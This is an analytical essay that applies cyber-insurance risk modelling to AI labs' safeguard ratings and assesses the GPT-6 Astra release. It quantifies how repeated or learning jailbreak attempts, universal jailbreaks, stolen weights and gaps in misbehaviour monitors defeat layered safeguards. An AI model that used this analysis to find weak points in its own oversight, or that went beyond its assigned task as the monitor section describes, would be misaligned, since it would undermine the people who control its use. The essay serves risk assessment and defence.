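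Two weeks later, the broker Marsh's third-quarter index gave a more mixed picture. Cyber rates fell another 4% worldwide, the thirteenth quarterly fall in a row, but were flat in the United States (Hemenway, 2026, *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*).

Dimon's figure can be consistent with a calm insurance market because he was talking about AI-related risk, not all cyber risk. A tenfold increase in losses from AI-assisted attacks would raise total losses by 18% if those attacks previously caused 2% of the total, and would nearly triple total losses if they caused 20%. An insurer would need to know that share to price policies using his figure, but insurers often don't find out which control failed, let alone whether the attacker used AI.

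One explanation for the low prices is that security controls are still working. The broker IMA's *Cyber Market Update* (2026) lists improved security among clients as one reason for them, alongside competition between insurers. Insurers and brokers told S&P Global that prices were still high enough to cover the risk. Some claims data fits this explanation. The average claim from Chubb's small and midsize clients fell from $215,000 to about $142,000, according to Hinton.

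The opposite explanation is that the risk has risen and prices have not caught up. The US loss ratio rose from 48.7% in 2024 to 53% in 2025, its highest since the ransomware years. NAIC calls the present market "the inverse of the 2021 hard market" and ties several threats, including the most capable AI models, to pressures that prices don't yet reflect. Christopher Graham, an analyst at AM Best, makes the same contrast in *AM Best reports split in US cyber insurance market* (Mixides, 2026). He says the ransomware surge led to immediate price increases, but this time losses are rising relative to premiums while prices keep falling.

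Chubb's large clients also fit the pessimistic explanation. Among companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, claims fell from 15 to about 10 per 100 policies, but the average claim doubled from $2.2 million to $4.4 million. Multiplying the two shows that the expected loss per policy rose by a third, from $330,000 to about $440,000, so an insurer that tracked only claim frequency would have wrongly concluded that its clients were getting safer.

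The rising loss ratio, like the falling one in 2022, is weaker evidence than it first appears because the ratio also depends on prices. If losses stay the same and prices fall by 8%, a ratio of 48.7% becomes 53%. Prices fell during 2025, so the ratio could have risen without any rise in risk. The number of claims rose 20%, but the number of policies rose 33%, mostly through small add-ons to other commercial policies.

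Insurers also had room to cut prices. The broker Howden, cited in NAIC's 2025 report, found that claims and expenses together had been averaging only 70% of premiums worldwide. With margins that high, competition could push prices down for some time even if risk was rising. Howden put prices 22% below their mid-2022 peak. Insurers now have less room to cut, and the broker Lockton thought in February 2026 that prices were "nearing the lower end of sustainability", according to Insurance Times.

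The evidence up to 2025 fits falling margins better than a large improvement in security or a large rise in losses. Claims from 2025 can't show how the newest AI models affect losses, since Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating that September. Some claims from 2025 are also still open. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that third-party claims, such as lawsuits from customers after a breach, are up 30% and take longer to settle. Cheap cyber insurance is therefore not good evidence that a lab's safeguards work, nor is the loss ratio good evidence that they don't.

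### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Losses can also rise even when controls remain as effective as before. If a control still stops 99% of attacks but AI makes them so cheap that criminals launch ten times as many, ten times as many get through. The same applies to an AI lab's safeguards when an attacker can keep trying.

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. A single try fails with probability 1 − p, and all n tries fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. So:

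chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries, because the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

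Making a safeguard ten times better means the attacker needs ten times as many tries for the same chance of success. That is a large obstacle for a person typing requests by hand, but a much smaller one for a program that sends them automatically.

Real tries are not independent, and assuming they are can overstate or understate the risk. If 1% of attackers know a method that always works and the other 99% know only methods that never do, the average success rate per try is still 1%. But an attacker picked at random has a 1% chance of succeeding in 100 tries, not the 63% that independence would imply. If a test reports only the average rate, readers can't tell which case applies.

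Learning, by contrast, raises an attacker's chance of success over repeated tries. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.1% chance, and each failure teaches enough to raise the chance by a twentieth of its current value. After 100 tries the chance of at least one success is about 93%, compared with 10% for someone who learns nothing. An attacker who has found a working jailbreak can also reuse it or pass it on, which gives other people a high chance on their first try. The number of attackers who have to find a method for themselves may therefore matter less than how quickly the lab notices and fixes a working jailbreak.

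Bans and detection make each try cost something. Let d be the chance that a failed try gets the account banned. The chance that an account succeeds before the lab bans it is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

With p at 1% and d at 10%, this comes to about 9%. Without bans, an attacker who never gave up would eventually succeed, but bans mean the attacker needs about 11 accounts on average. If each account costs $50 to set up, the total is about $550. If the lab's identity checks raise the cost per account to $5,000, the total is about $55,000, or 100 times as much, with the same classifier. The number of accounts that testers can open without detection, one of the kinds of evidence OpenAI lists, therefore deserves as much attention as a block rate.

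Detection still helps after a jailbreak succeeds, since an attack usually takes more than one answer. If an operation needs 20 harmful answers and each has a 10% chance of getting the account banned, only 12% of accounts will last long enough to get them all. The benefit disappears if the lab reviews accounts only after the operation is over, and it shrinks if the attacker can carry on from a new account.

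A cost of $55,000 would put off many amateurs, but probably not a successful ransomware gang. The average ransomware claim worldwide is about $713,000, according to Insurance Business' article on the spy chiefs. A claim covers much besides the ransom, but a gang that received only a small part of that amount could still make a profit. A government that wants to disable a power grid may not care about profit.

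### An expiry date, an attacker budget and a trigger for revision

An insurer's estimate lapses when the policy does, usually after a year. A lab's rating has no such end unless the lab sets one. A sensible expiry date depends on how fast the risk is growing and how much room the lab left when it gave the rating:

months until expiry = months for the risk to double × log₂(acceptable risk / estimated risk)

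Suppose a lab estimates residual risk at $5 million a year and considers $20 million acceptable. The risk can double twice before it reaches the limit. If it doubles every three months, as attackers learn and their tools improve, the rating is valid for six months. A rating already at the limit should expire immediately. The doubling time is hard to estimate, but a lab that can't give even a rough figure has no basis for keeping its rating in force indefinitely.

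The attacker budget is the most money, time, skill and number of accounts that the rating assumes an attacker will use. Without it, "attackers are unlikely to succeed" can't be true or false, because nearly any safeguard fails if someone tries for long enough. The budget also has to match the testing behind the rating. If testers make 1,000 independent tries and all of them fail, the true success rate could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 tries has a 26% chance of success, and one who makes 1,000 has a 95% chance. To show that an attacker with 100 tries has less than a 1% chance, the lab would need about 30,000 tries, all of them failures. Skilled testers who learn as they go provide more evidence than this count suggests, but a few days of their work can't support a claim about a gang that spends six months.

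A trigger for revision is an event, named in advance, that cancels the rating before its expiry date. The broker CRC Group lists events that could push cyber insurance prices up again in CRC Group's *2026 Cyber + Technology State of the Market at a Glance* (2026). They include a large cloud outage, a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure and widespread fraud using AI. These would be poor triggers for a lab, because by then the harm has happened. Better ones come earlier:

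- testers get past the safeguards for less than the stated budget
- a working jailbreak circulates publicly for longer than the lab's promised repair time
- the price of a usable account falls below the figure in the rating
- the lab gives the model new tools, or opens a new route to it
- an investigation finds that a real attacker used the model for a purpose the rating called unlikely

OpenAI's 2026 legal framework comes close to this by committing the company to record foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasoning. If OpenAI published those conditions, perhaps without the sensitive details, outsiders could hold the company to them.

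With invented numbers, a rating that meets all three requirements might read: "Until 30 June, an attacker who spends up to $100,000, three months and 50 accounts has less than a 5% chance of getting enough help for a major attack. The rating lapses early if testers succeed for less." Once it lapses, the lab should return to the model's inherent risk rating until new tests justify another downgrade. If an old rating stays in force until someone proves it wrong, the lab has little reason to retest quickly.

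## Allowing for one failure that reaches everyone

Even a rating with an expiry date and an attacker budget can be far too low if one event disables a safeguard for many attackers at once. Insurers face the same problem, which they call accumulation, when a single event causes losses at many clients. Controls that make each client safer may do little to prevent accumulation.

### An average year and a very bad year

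Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. It expects 20 claims a year, costing $20 million. If the claims are independent, the total doesn't vary much, and the insurer will get more than 32 claims in fewer than one year in 200.

All the clients then adopt a control that halves their claims, to $10 million a year. But 200 of them use the same software, and each year there is a 1-in-200 chance that an attack through that software hits all 200 at once. If the control doesn't stop this attack, the attack would cost $200 million, the same as without the control.

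| | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims in an average year | $20 million | $10 million |
| Shared attack, averaged over all years | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected loss | $21 million | $11 million |
| Loss in a year with the shared attack | $220 million | $210 million |

The control cuts the expected loss by almost half but the loss in the worst year by less than 5%. If the insurer keeps 35% of premiums for costs and profit, it collects about $17 million a year, so the worst year costs it more than 12 years of premiums. It needs spare capital or insurance of its own to survive that. An insurer with 20 years of claims data has a 90% chance of never having seen the attack, so its records would probably give no warning.

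Insurers call this a 1-in-200-year loss, meaning the chance of losing at least that much in any given year is 0.5%. Despite the name, the loss could come next year, and the chance of at least one such loss within ten years is about 5%.

### How catastrophe models work

Since claims data can't show how large such a loss would be, insurers buy catastrophe models from specialist companies. A typical model works in four steps:

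1. List scenarios and give each a yearly probability. CyberCube, one of the main vendors, describes three types that most modellers use: a widespread cloud outage, a widespread ransomware or data-wiping attack, and a widespread privacy breach.
2. Work out which clients depend on the supplier or software that fails in each scenario. A supplier whose failure would stop many companies is a single point of failure.
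3. Estimate each client's loss, then apply the terms of its policy, such as the deductible and the limit.
4. Simulate many possible years and rank them by total loss. In 10,000 simulated years, the 1-in-200-year loss is the 50th largest.

In an early study, CyberCube and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2019) estimated the 1-in-100-year loss for US cyber insurance at $14.6 billion, more than six times what US-based insurers collected in cyber premiums that year.

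The first step is especially hard for cyberattacks. Moody's, which also sells a model, points out that a hurricane does much the same damage if it lands a hundred yards away, so a model doesn't need a separate scenario for each landing point. Moody's thinks it would take billions of separate scenarios to cover cyber risk.

### NotPetya and the policies nobody had counted

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread to at least 64 countries. Attackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, and hidden malicious code in the program's updates. Customers' computers installed the code as a normal update from a trusted supplier. At the drug company Merck, NotPetya infected about 10,000 machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all, according to *Merck & Co., Inc. vs. Ace American Insurance Company* (New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, 2023).

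PCS, a unit of Verisk that tallies insurers' losses, first estimated that the cyberattack on Merck would cost insurers $275 million under cyber policies alone (Artemis' *PCS puts Merck malware cyber loss estimate at $275m*). PCS later put the total at roughly $2 billion, of which Merck's cyber policy accounted for $250 million (Artemis' *Merck & silent cyber impacts drove Petya industry loss*). The other $1.75 billion was "silent cyber", meaning losses under policies that insurers hadn't written or priced with cyberattacks in mind. The first estimate was close for the policies it covered, but it left out seven times as much in losses under other policies.

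The $1.75 billion figure may be too high, because it equals the full limits of Merck's property policies, while InformationWeek (2024) reports that Merck claimed $1.4 billion. Even at $1.4 billion, the property policies faced more than five times the loss that the cyber policy did.

PCS put insurers' total loss from NotPetya at just under $3.3 billion, about 90% of it silent. The malware reached many companies, but Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* attributes more than 80% of the insured loss to two of them. WannaCry, another 2017 attack, caused an estimated $4 billion of economic damage but cost insurers only $50–60 million. The size of an attack is therefore a poor guide to what insurers will pay, which depends heavily on who the victims are and what their policies say.

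Merck's property insurers mostly refused to pay. Their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by governments, and their consultants had concluded that Russia was very likely behind the NotPetya attack. A trial court ruled for Merck in 2021. It found that the insurers had known cyberattacks were becoming more common but had not changed the wording, so Merck could reasonably expect the exclusion to cover only traditional warfare. The appeal court agreed in May 2023. The eight insurers still in the case, which were disputing about $699 million, settled on confidential terms in January 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024).

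Insurers were slow to deal with silent cyber. More than four years after NotPetya, CyberCube, AM Best and the broker Aon estimated that US property insurers still faced $12.5 billion of unpriced cyber losses in a 1-in-100-year case (Claims Journal, *Property Insurers Exposed to $12.5B in 'Silent Cyber' Losses, Market Analysts Say*, 2021). In March 2023, Lloyd's issued four new clauses excluding cyberwar. Clearer exclusions make an insurer's estimate more reliable but don't reduce the harm. Similarly, a lab could make its rating easier to defend by leaving out attacks by governments, but the rating would then exclude attacks like NotPetya.

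### CrowdStrike, where the control caused the loss

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, which sells endpoint detection software, sent customers a routine update with a coding error that crashed their Windows machines. Airlines cancelled or delayed more than 7,000 flights, and the outage also disrupted hospitals, shops and banks. Guy Carpenter's *A Closer Look* (2024) explains that most suppliers couldn't have caused such a failure, because their software lacks this high-level access to the operating system. CrowdStrike's product had it because its purpose was to protect the machine.

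CyberCube and the insurer Parametrix published estimates within a week, and Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024) reports both. Artemis' *Parametrix estimates CrowdStrike insured losses at between $540m and $1.08bn* says that Parametrix expected cyber policies to cover only 10% to 20% of the damage. Coalition's estimate is from Insurance Insider US's *Coalition puts CrowdStrike industry loss at $960mn or under* (2024). The PCS figure, which followed a survey of the market, is from Carrier Management (2024).

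| Estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Parametrix, July | All direct losses at Fortune 500 companies, except Microsoft | $5.4 billion |
| Parametrix, July | The insured part of those losses | $540 million to $1.08 billion |
| CyberCube, July | Insured losses worldwide | $400 million to $1.5 billion |
| Coalition, July | Insured losses of US cyber policyholders | At most $960 million, possibly under $300 million |
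| Guy Carpenter, August | Insured losses worldwide | $300 million to $1 billion |
| PCS, August | Insured losses under cyber cover | At least $250 million |

CyberCube and Parametrix give similar ranges, but CyberCube's covers the whole world and Parametrix's covers only 500 large American companies. Parametrix's lowest figure is still higher than CyberCube's.

Later evidence favours the lower estimates. A year after the outage, Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* reported that people in the industry considered the financial effects negligible, though this was an impression and not a count of claims. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026), a study of past cyber catastrophes, puts the economic loss at $1.7 billion, less than a third of Parametrix's figure. It rejects the higher figure largely because that figure clashes with estimates of the insured loss.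 This isn't a strong reason on its own, because the insured loss could also be small if few of the victims' losses were insured, and Fortune (2024) reported at the time that the vast majority of the damage would be uninsured.

Insurers paid little partly because of policy terms and luck. CrowdStrike released a fix within about an hour, and policies typically cover lost business only after the first 4 to 12 hours. There was no ransom to pay and no stolen data to investigate. Guy Carpenter estimates that the outage affected fewer than 1% of the world's companies with cyber insurance, and that a ransomware attack on a widely used operating system could cost insurers about twice as much.

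The outage also complicates the case for rewarding security controls. In Marsh's data, companies that ran endpoint detection on more of their computers had fewer breaches. But a bad update can crash any computer running this software, and nearly 60% of the Fortune 500 bought theirs from CrowdStrike. According to CyberCube, cited by S&P Global, CrowdStrike's customers included many companies that were themselves single points of failure. An insurer that gives every client a discount for the same product may reduce ordinary claims while increasing its exposure to a single failure that affects many clients at once.

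Guy Carpenter argues that insurers should worry about several medium-sized events in one year as well as a single very large one. It counts five such medium-sized events in just over a year, including CrowdStrike and Change Healthcare. Each had a limited effect, but if several fell within one reinsurance contract, they could add more than ten points to the industry's loss ratio.

### How far the models disagree

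In 2023, Guy Carpenter compared the models of CyberCube, Guidewire Cyence and Moody's RMS using data on 1.8 million policies. For a 1-in-50-year event, the lowest estimate was $5 billion and the highest was about five times that (Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber loss models still render a scatterplot, variance runs high* (2023)). The estimates of a 1-in-200-year global loss ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion (Singh, 2024). An insurer that held only enough capital for the lowest estimate would have less than half of what it needed if the highest were right.

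Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the Lens* (2024) repeated the exercise with newer versions of the models and a sample of 50,000 insured risks, and measured how much the three estimates differed for each risk. In the industries and countries it charts, the standard deviation of the estimates was roughly as large as their average. Three models that put a company's yearly catastrophe loss at $1,000, $2,000 and $9,000 would differ by about that much.

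The vendors disagree partly because small companies publish little about their technology, so each vendor fills the gaps with its own assumptions. They also disagree about what could cause the most extreme losses and how large those losses could get. Between model versions, Cyence removed some of its most severe events because it doubted they were plausible, and CyberCube raised its estimates of extreme losses because it now thought more companies would be affected. Guy Carpenter found that the modelled losses were "not necessarily converging."

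Johansmeyer thinks people fear cyber catastrophes more than the evidence warrants. He collected 24 events since 1998 and found that those from 1998 to 2004 caused 82% of the total damage, adjusted for inflation. No event since 2009 has reached the average of $14.8 billion. His data are rough, as he admits, and many of the estimates come from popular articles with no stated method. The record is also too short to settle the matter, because a 1-in-200-year event had an 87% chance of not occurring in those 27 years. We therefore can't infer much from its absence about how bad it would be. Still, his evidence is a good reason to doubt anyone who treats the largest modelled loss as the likely one.

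### What the 2026 models say about AI

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, CyberCube published *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026). CyberCube's model gives a 25% chance that the industry's loss ratio will exceed its plan by ten points in a given year, a 10% chance of 20 points, and a low-single-digit percentage chance of 30 points. For comparison, the US ratio rose by 22 points in 2020, when ransomware surged. CyberCube's odds come from the model's existing settings, so they aren't an estimate of what Mythos will do.

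CyberCube's catastrophe model also has a "High" setting for periods when attacks are easier to launch or attackers are less afraid of causing visible disruption. The company thinks both conditions may now hold. The Casualty Actuarial Society suggests in an actuaries' magazine reviewing the event frequencies used in catastrophe models, especially for failures at large cloud providers. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says systems like Mythos significantly increase the chance that someone finds and exploits a single hidden flaw.

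The example portfolio shows why insurers may not notice such a change. If AI makes the shared attack ten times more likely, its yearly chance rises from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20. With the control in place, the insurer's expected loss nearly doubles, from $11 million to $20 million a year, although ordinary claims stay the same. Even then, there is a 77% chance that the attack won't happen in the next five years.

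AI models can also be the shared supplier. The RAND report that Hinton summarises includes two ways this could happen. One attack could work against many AI systems, or a failure at a model company or cloud provider could reach every customer. *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) describes CyberCube's newer framework for AI losses, which puts such supply failures in their own category. The framework sorts losses but leaves each insurer to work out which of its policies would pay. CyberCube also warns that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but not what it uses Claude for. Without that information, the second step of a catastrophe model is mostly guesswork.

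Better defences could offset some of the added risk. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, notes that frontier models help defenders too, though the costs may favour attackers. It expects the effect on systemic risk to depend on who can get the best tools, who has the computing power to run them, and what attackers stand to gain. No one has yet measured these factors well enough to say how much more likely a catastrophe has become.

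### Three layers that fail together

AI labs usually rely on several layers of safeguards, as OpenAI does for Astra. Suppose a lab has three layers that each stop 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share that gets through is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But some attacks may defeat all three layers for the same reason. If s is the share of attacks that do, and each layer misses 10% of the rest independently, then:

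share that gets through = s + (1 − s) × 0.1³

| Attacks that defeat every layer together | Get past three layers | Get past four layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.01% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 5.01% |

If 5% of attacks can defeat every layer at once, about 5% get through, fifty times the figure calculated by assuming that the layers fail independently. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness barely helps, but one that stops 90% of the shared failures would reduce the figure to about 0.5%, so having layers with different weaknesses matters more than having many layers.

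Testing each layer separately can't reveal the problem. A layer that misses the shared 5% of attacks and another 5% of its own stops 90% in total, the same as a layer that fails independently. The lab has to run attacks against all the layers together, and a fairly small test can detect a large shared weakness. If 5% of attacks get through all the layers, 60 representative attacks have a 95% chance of including at least one success. Confirming the 0.1% figure would take about 3,000 attacks with no successes.

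The word "representative" is important here. If the testers try only the attacks that the lab trained its safeguards to stop, both tests will make the safeguards look better than they are.

### How safeguards can fail together at an AI lab

A universal jailbreak works across many different forbidden requests. Refusals and classifiers may both fail to stop it, because both depend on AI models reading the same text, and the lab may have trained those models on similar examples. An identity check or a limit on new accounts doesn't depend on how someone words a request, so it can still work when refusals and classifiers fail.

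A universal jailbreak also makes attackers likely to succeed or fail together. Suppose 10,000 people try to misuse a model in a year, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of success. About ten will succeed. Now suppose instead that each year there is a 0.1% chance that someone publishes a jailbreak that works for all 10,000. The expected number of successes is still ten a year, but nobody succeeds in 999 years out of 1,000, and everyone succeeds in the remaining year. The lab could learn almost nothing about the risk of such a year from a record with no successful misuse.

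Stolen model weights are worse than a jailbreak, because a lab can fix a jailbreak but can't take back the weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The thief's copy runs without the lab's classifiers, monitoring, bans or identity checks. It may still refuse some requests, but the thief can train it not to. CyberCube says a leak of Mythos could force insurers to change their prices.

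Even a small chance of theft can dominate a rating. The invented model from earlier would cause $500 million of damage a year without safeguards, and safeguards that are 99% effective would leave $5 million. Add a 2% yearly chance that someone steals the weights and causes the full $500 million. Residual risk rises to about $15 million, and theft accounts for two-thirds of it. Improving the safeguards from 99% to 99.9% lowers the total only to about $10.5 million. Halving the chance of theft lowers it just as much, to about $10 million. (This counts only one year's damage, although a thief could keep using the model for longer.)

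A configuration error can also disable several safeguards at once, as when one setting switched off both blocking and logging for Anthropic's contractors. Layers that run on the same servers, read the same list of exempt accounts or receive updates through the same system can all fail because of one mistake. A lab can limit the damage by applying each update to a small share of traffic first. But that leaves most traffic on the older version for longer, which is a problem if the update fixes a jailbreak that people are already using. Guy Carpenter describes the same trade-off for security software, where delaying updates gives attackers more time.

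Insurers handle these risks by estimating the loss in a very bad year separately from the average loss, and a lab could do the same. For the invented model, an average of "about $15 million a year" would be correct but misleading, because the damage is about $5 million in most years and $500 million if someone steals the weights. The lab should publish both amounts, the chance of the larger one, and the failures it counted in estimating that chance.

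## Judging the GPT-6 Astra release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public on 3 September 2026, 27 days after saying that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model's hacking ability. By then it had confirmed the rating, but it released the model because it judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI gives no separate score for residual risk, but this is in effect a downgrade, because it placed the inherent risk at the top of its scale and found the residual risk low enough for general release.

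Most of the public evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the document in which a lab describes a model's tests and safeguards.

### What Astra can do

The most direct evidence comes from two lab tests in which OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into real, widely used software. The experts monitored the tests for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas. Astra had the source code, common research tools and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of a task).

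One target was a web browser. After 29 hours, Astra had built an exploit chain (a series of flaws used together) that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections. Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. The other target was a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws and built an attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

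Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, evaluated Astra on its own test, FrontierCyber, which has 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. The successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol.

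Irregular's result seems to conflict with OpenAI's own success against hardened software, though the two may have used different targets, time limits and definitions of "hardened". A model counts as Critical if it can build zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's wording suggests that it relied on the first condition, but the expert-led tests it describes cover only two hardened systems. The rating is still reasonable, because such tests give a lower bound on the model's ability, and overrating inherent risk is safer than underrating it. A generally hostile review on the forum LessWrong, *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, also accepts the Critical rating.

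The benchmark scores add less evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because Astra's training data included some old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with another it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On this version, Astra still did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days.

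### The harms and the safeguards

OpenAI considered three catastrophes:

- someone uses Astra to write an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely deployed system
- an attack disrupts industrial controls or other critical infrastructure
- a major intrusion into the international financial system has multibillion-dollar consequences

For each scenario, it assessed whether Astra reduces the skill, time, money or effort needed by both well-resourced attackers and smaller groups. This is more specific than the 2025 framework, which named no skill level. But the size of the harm is still unclear. An intrusion that caused $5 billion in losses would match the third scenario but fall far short of the framework's threshold for severe harm.

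To limit misuse, OpenAI trains Astra to refuse harmful requests. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. A fast classifier checks every conversation and passes those about hacking to a slower reasoning model, which can block the answer. In higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while a further check runs. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts.

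Ordinary users aren't supposed to get help with chained exploits or large-scale automated searches for flaws. Vetted defenders can get more help through Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted access programme. Its Daybreak Blue tier raises the share of proof-of-concept exploit tasks that Astra completes from 2.4% to 92%. A proof-of-concept exploit shows that a flaw is real, which helps defenders decide what to fix first. On simulated attacks like those companies commission to test their own defences, the completion rate rises from 7.4% to 76.9%. Some restrictions remain under Daybreak Blue. In a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with this access.

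A different set of safeguards is meant to stop Astra from attacking something on its own initiative. OpenAI trained it to stay within its assigned task, and a monitor checks its reasoning and actions for signs that it has gone beyond that task.

### How OpenAI tested the safeguards against misuse

| Test | Production classifiers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts | Off | Astra refused 91.5%, Sol 59.0% |
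| Attackers that adapt over a conversation | Off | Astra did better than earlier models, but still failed some tests |
| Known jailbreaks, and variations on them | On | No working exploits on ExploitBench |
| Internal searches for new jailbreaks | On | Found some that gave help with exploits; OpenAI then added mitigations |
| Four private outside teams | On | No jailbreak that met the criteria for a serious one |

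The 91.5% result for cyber prompts has a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4%, which implies that the test used roughly 350 prompts and that Astra gave unsafe help on about 30 of them. Cyber was also the weakest of the five categories in this test. Astra refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of the prompts about biology and violence.

AI attackers wrote the prompts, with instructions to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The comparison with Sol therefore favors Astra, since the prompts targeted Sol's generation and OpenAI could train Astra afterwards. The review *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next* says Astra gets to "move last". To allow for this, OpenAI took half the prompts from a held-out attacker, which had not produced any of Astra's training data. That is a good design, but the published 91.5% refusal rate combines both halves. If all the failures were in the held-out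 half, Astra refused only 83% of the attacks in that half.

The result from the four outside teams is stronger evidence in one way, because they attacked the model with its classifiers on. They could also see which safeguard had blocked each attempt, which a real attacker can't. A jailbreak counted as serious only if it unlocked forbidden help without making the model much worse at hacking. But OpenAI doesn't report how long the teams worked, what they spent or how many attempts they made.

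The Astra card reports no attempt by the UK's AISI to jailbreak the model's cyber safeguards, though it includes AISI's work on whether humans can monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for the previous model in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix those specific jailbreaks before release, but AISI expected to find similar ones. Given that record, a failed attempt by AISI to jailbreak Astra would have been more convincing evidence for the safeguards than a failed attempt by almost anyone else.

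### Do the results measure harm?

The Daybreak figures and the jailbreak test both measure what the model does when someone asks for help. In the Daybreak figures, which describe people who ask openly, ordinary access cuts the completion of exploit tasks by about 97% compared with vetted access (1 − 2.4/92). The jailbreak test, which describes people who use tricks, puts the effectiveness of refusals alone at 91.5%. Neither percentage is the share of harm prevented.

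The outside teams' test comes closer. They used ExploitBench to check whether a jailbroken Astra could still produce a working attack, which matters more than whether it said something forbidden. Astra may have seen some of the flaws before, but that isn't a problem here, because any safeguard failure should be easy to notice if the model can easily solve the tasks. But ExploitBench covers only attacks on one browser component, starting from known flaws, so it can't show how much a jailbreak would help someone trying to disrupt a power station or move through a bank's network.

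It is also unclear whether the safeguards improved faster than the model's ability. Between Sol and Astra, the share of jailbreak prompts that got unsafe help fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of about 4.8. If refusals were the only safeguard and the test represented real attacks, residual risk would have fallen as long as Astra's inherent risk was less than about 4.8 times Sol's. The true improvement in refusals is probably smaller, because the prompts targeted older models.

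Nobody has published an estimate of how much the inherent risk grew. Astra solved 2.5 times as many FrontierCyber challenges as Sol, but harm needn't grow in proportion to solved challenges. OpenAI found in July that Sol could produce pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a hardened target without human help. Astra combined such pieces into complete attacks. For an attacker who lacks the skill to do that, the change could be much larger than a factor of 2.5.

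### Where the safeguards are looser or missing

The two-step classifiers scan all conversations, so their coverage on the public routes seems high. The monitor for the model's own misbehaviour covers less. OpenAI doesn't run it on one developer interface, because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there. On another, the monitor can check some requests only individually, and can't link them into a longer sequence of actions or automatically pause the conversation. The monitor also runs alongside the model, so harmful actions can happen before it intervenes.

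Daybreak Blue is the more important gap for misuse, since 92% completion means that the safeguards on exploit creation are mostly off. Suppose that of every 100 people who try to build an exploit with Astra for an attack, one has a stolen Daybreak Blue account and the other 99 have ordinary access. At the published completion rates, that one person would account for about 28% of the successes. (The rates come from tests of defensive work, so this is only an illustration.)

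To reduce that risk, OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security, restricts access from high-risk places, and began with a small group of testers. Its threat model includes stolen accounts and approved users who go beyond their approved work. But the system card doesn't report how many people have Daybreak Blue access or whether anyone tried to get it under a false identity. Without that information, an outsider can't combine the risks from ordinary and vetted users into one rating.

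### What ten tries would do

The jailbreak result looks less reassuring for an attacker who can try more than once. If each try has an 8.5% chance of success and the tries are independent:

chance of at least one success in ten tries = 1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 59%

At the two ends of the confidence interval, the answer would be 44% or 71%. For Sol, it would be over 99%.

The 59% figure is too high to serve as a forecast of how often real attackers will succeed. The classifiers were off during the test, so many of the successful prompts might fail against the product. Each success in the test was one unsafe answer, but an attack needs many. OpenAI may also ban an account before its tenth try.

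The figure could be too low for other reasons. Real attackers can design new prompts for Astra, learn from each failure and copy what works for others. The attempts also aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

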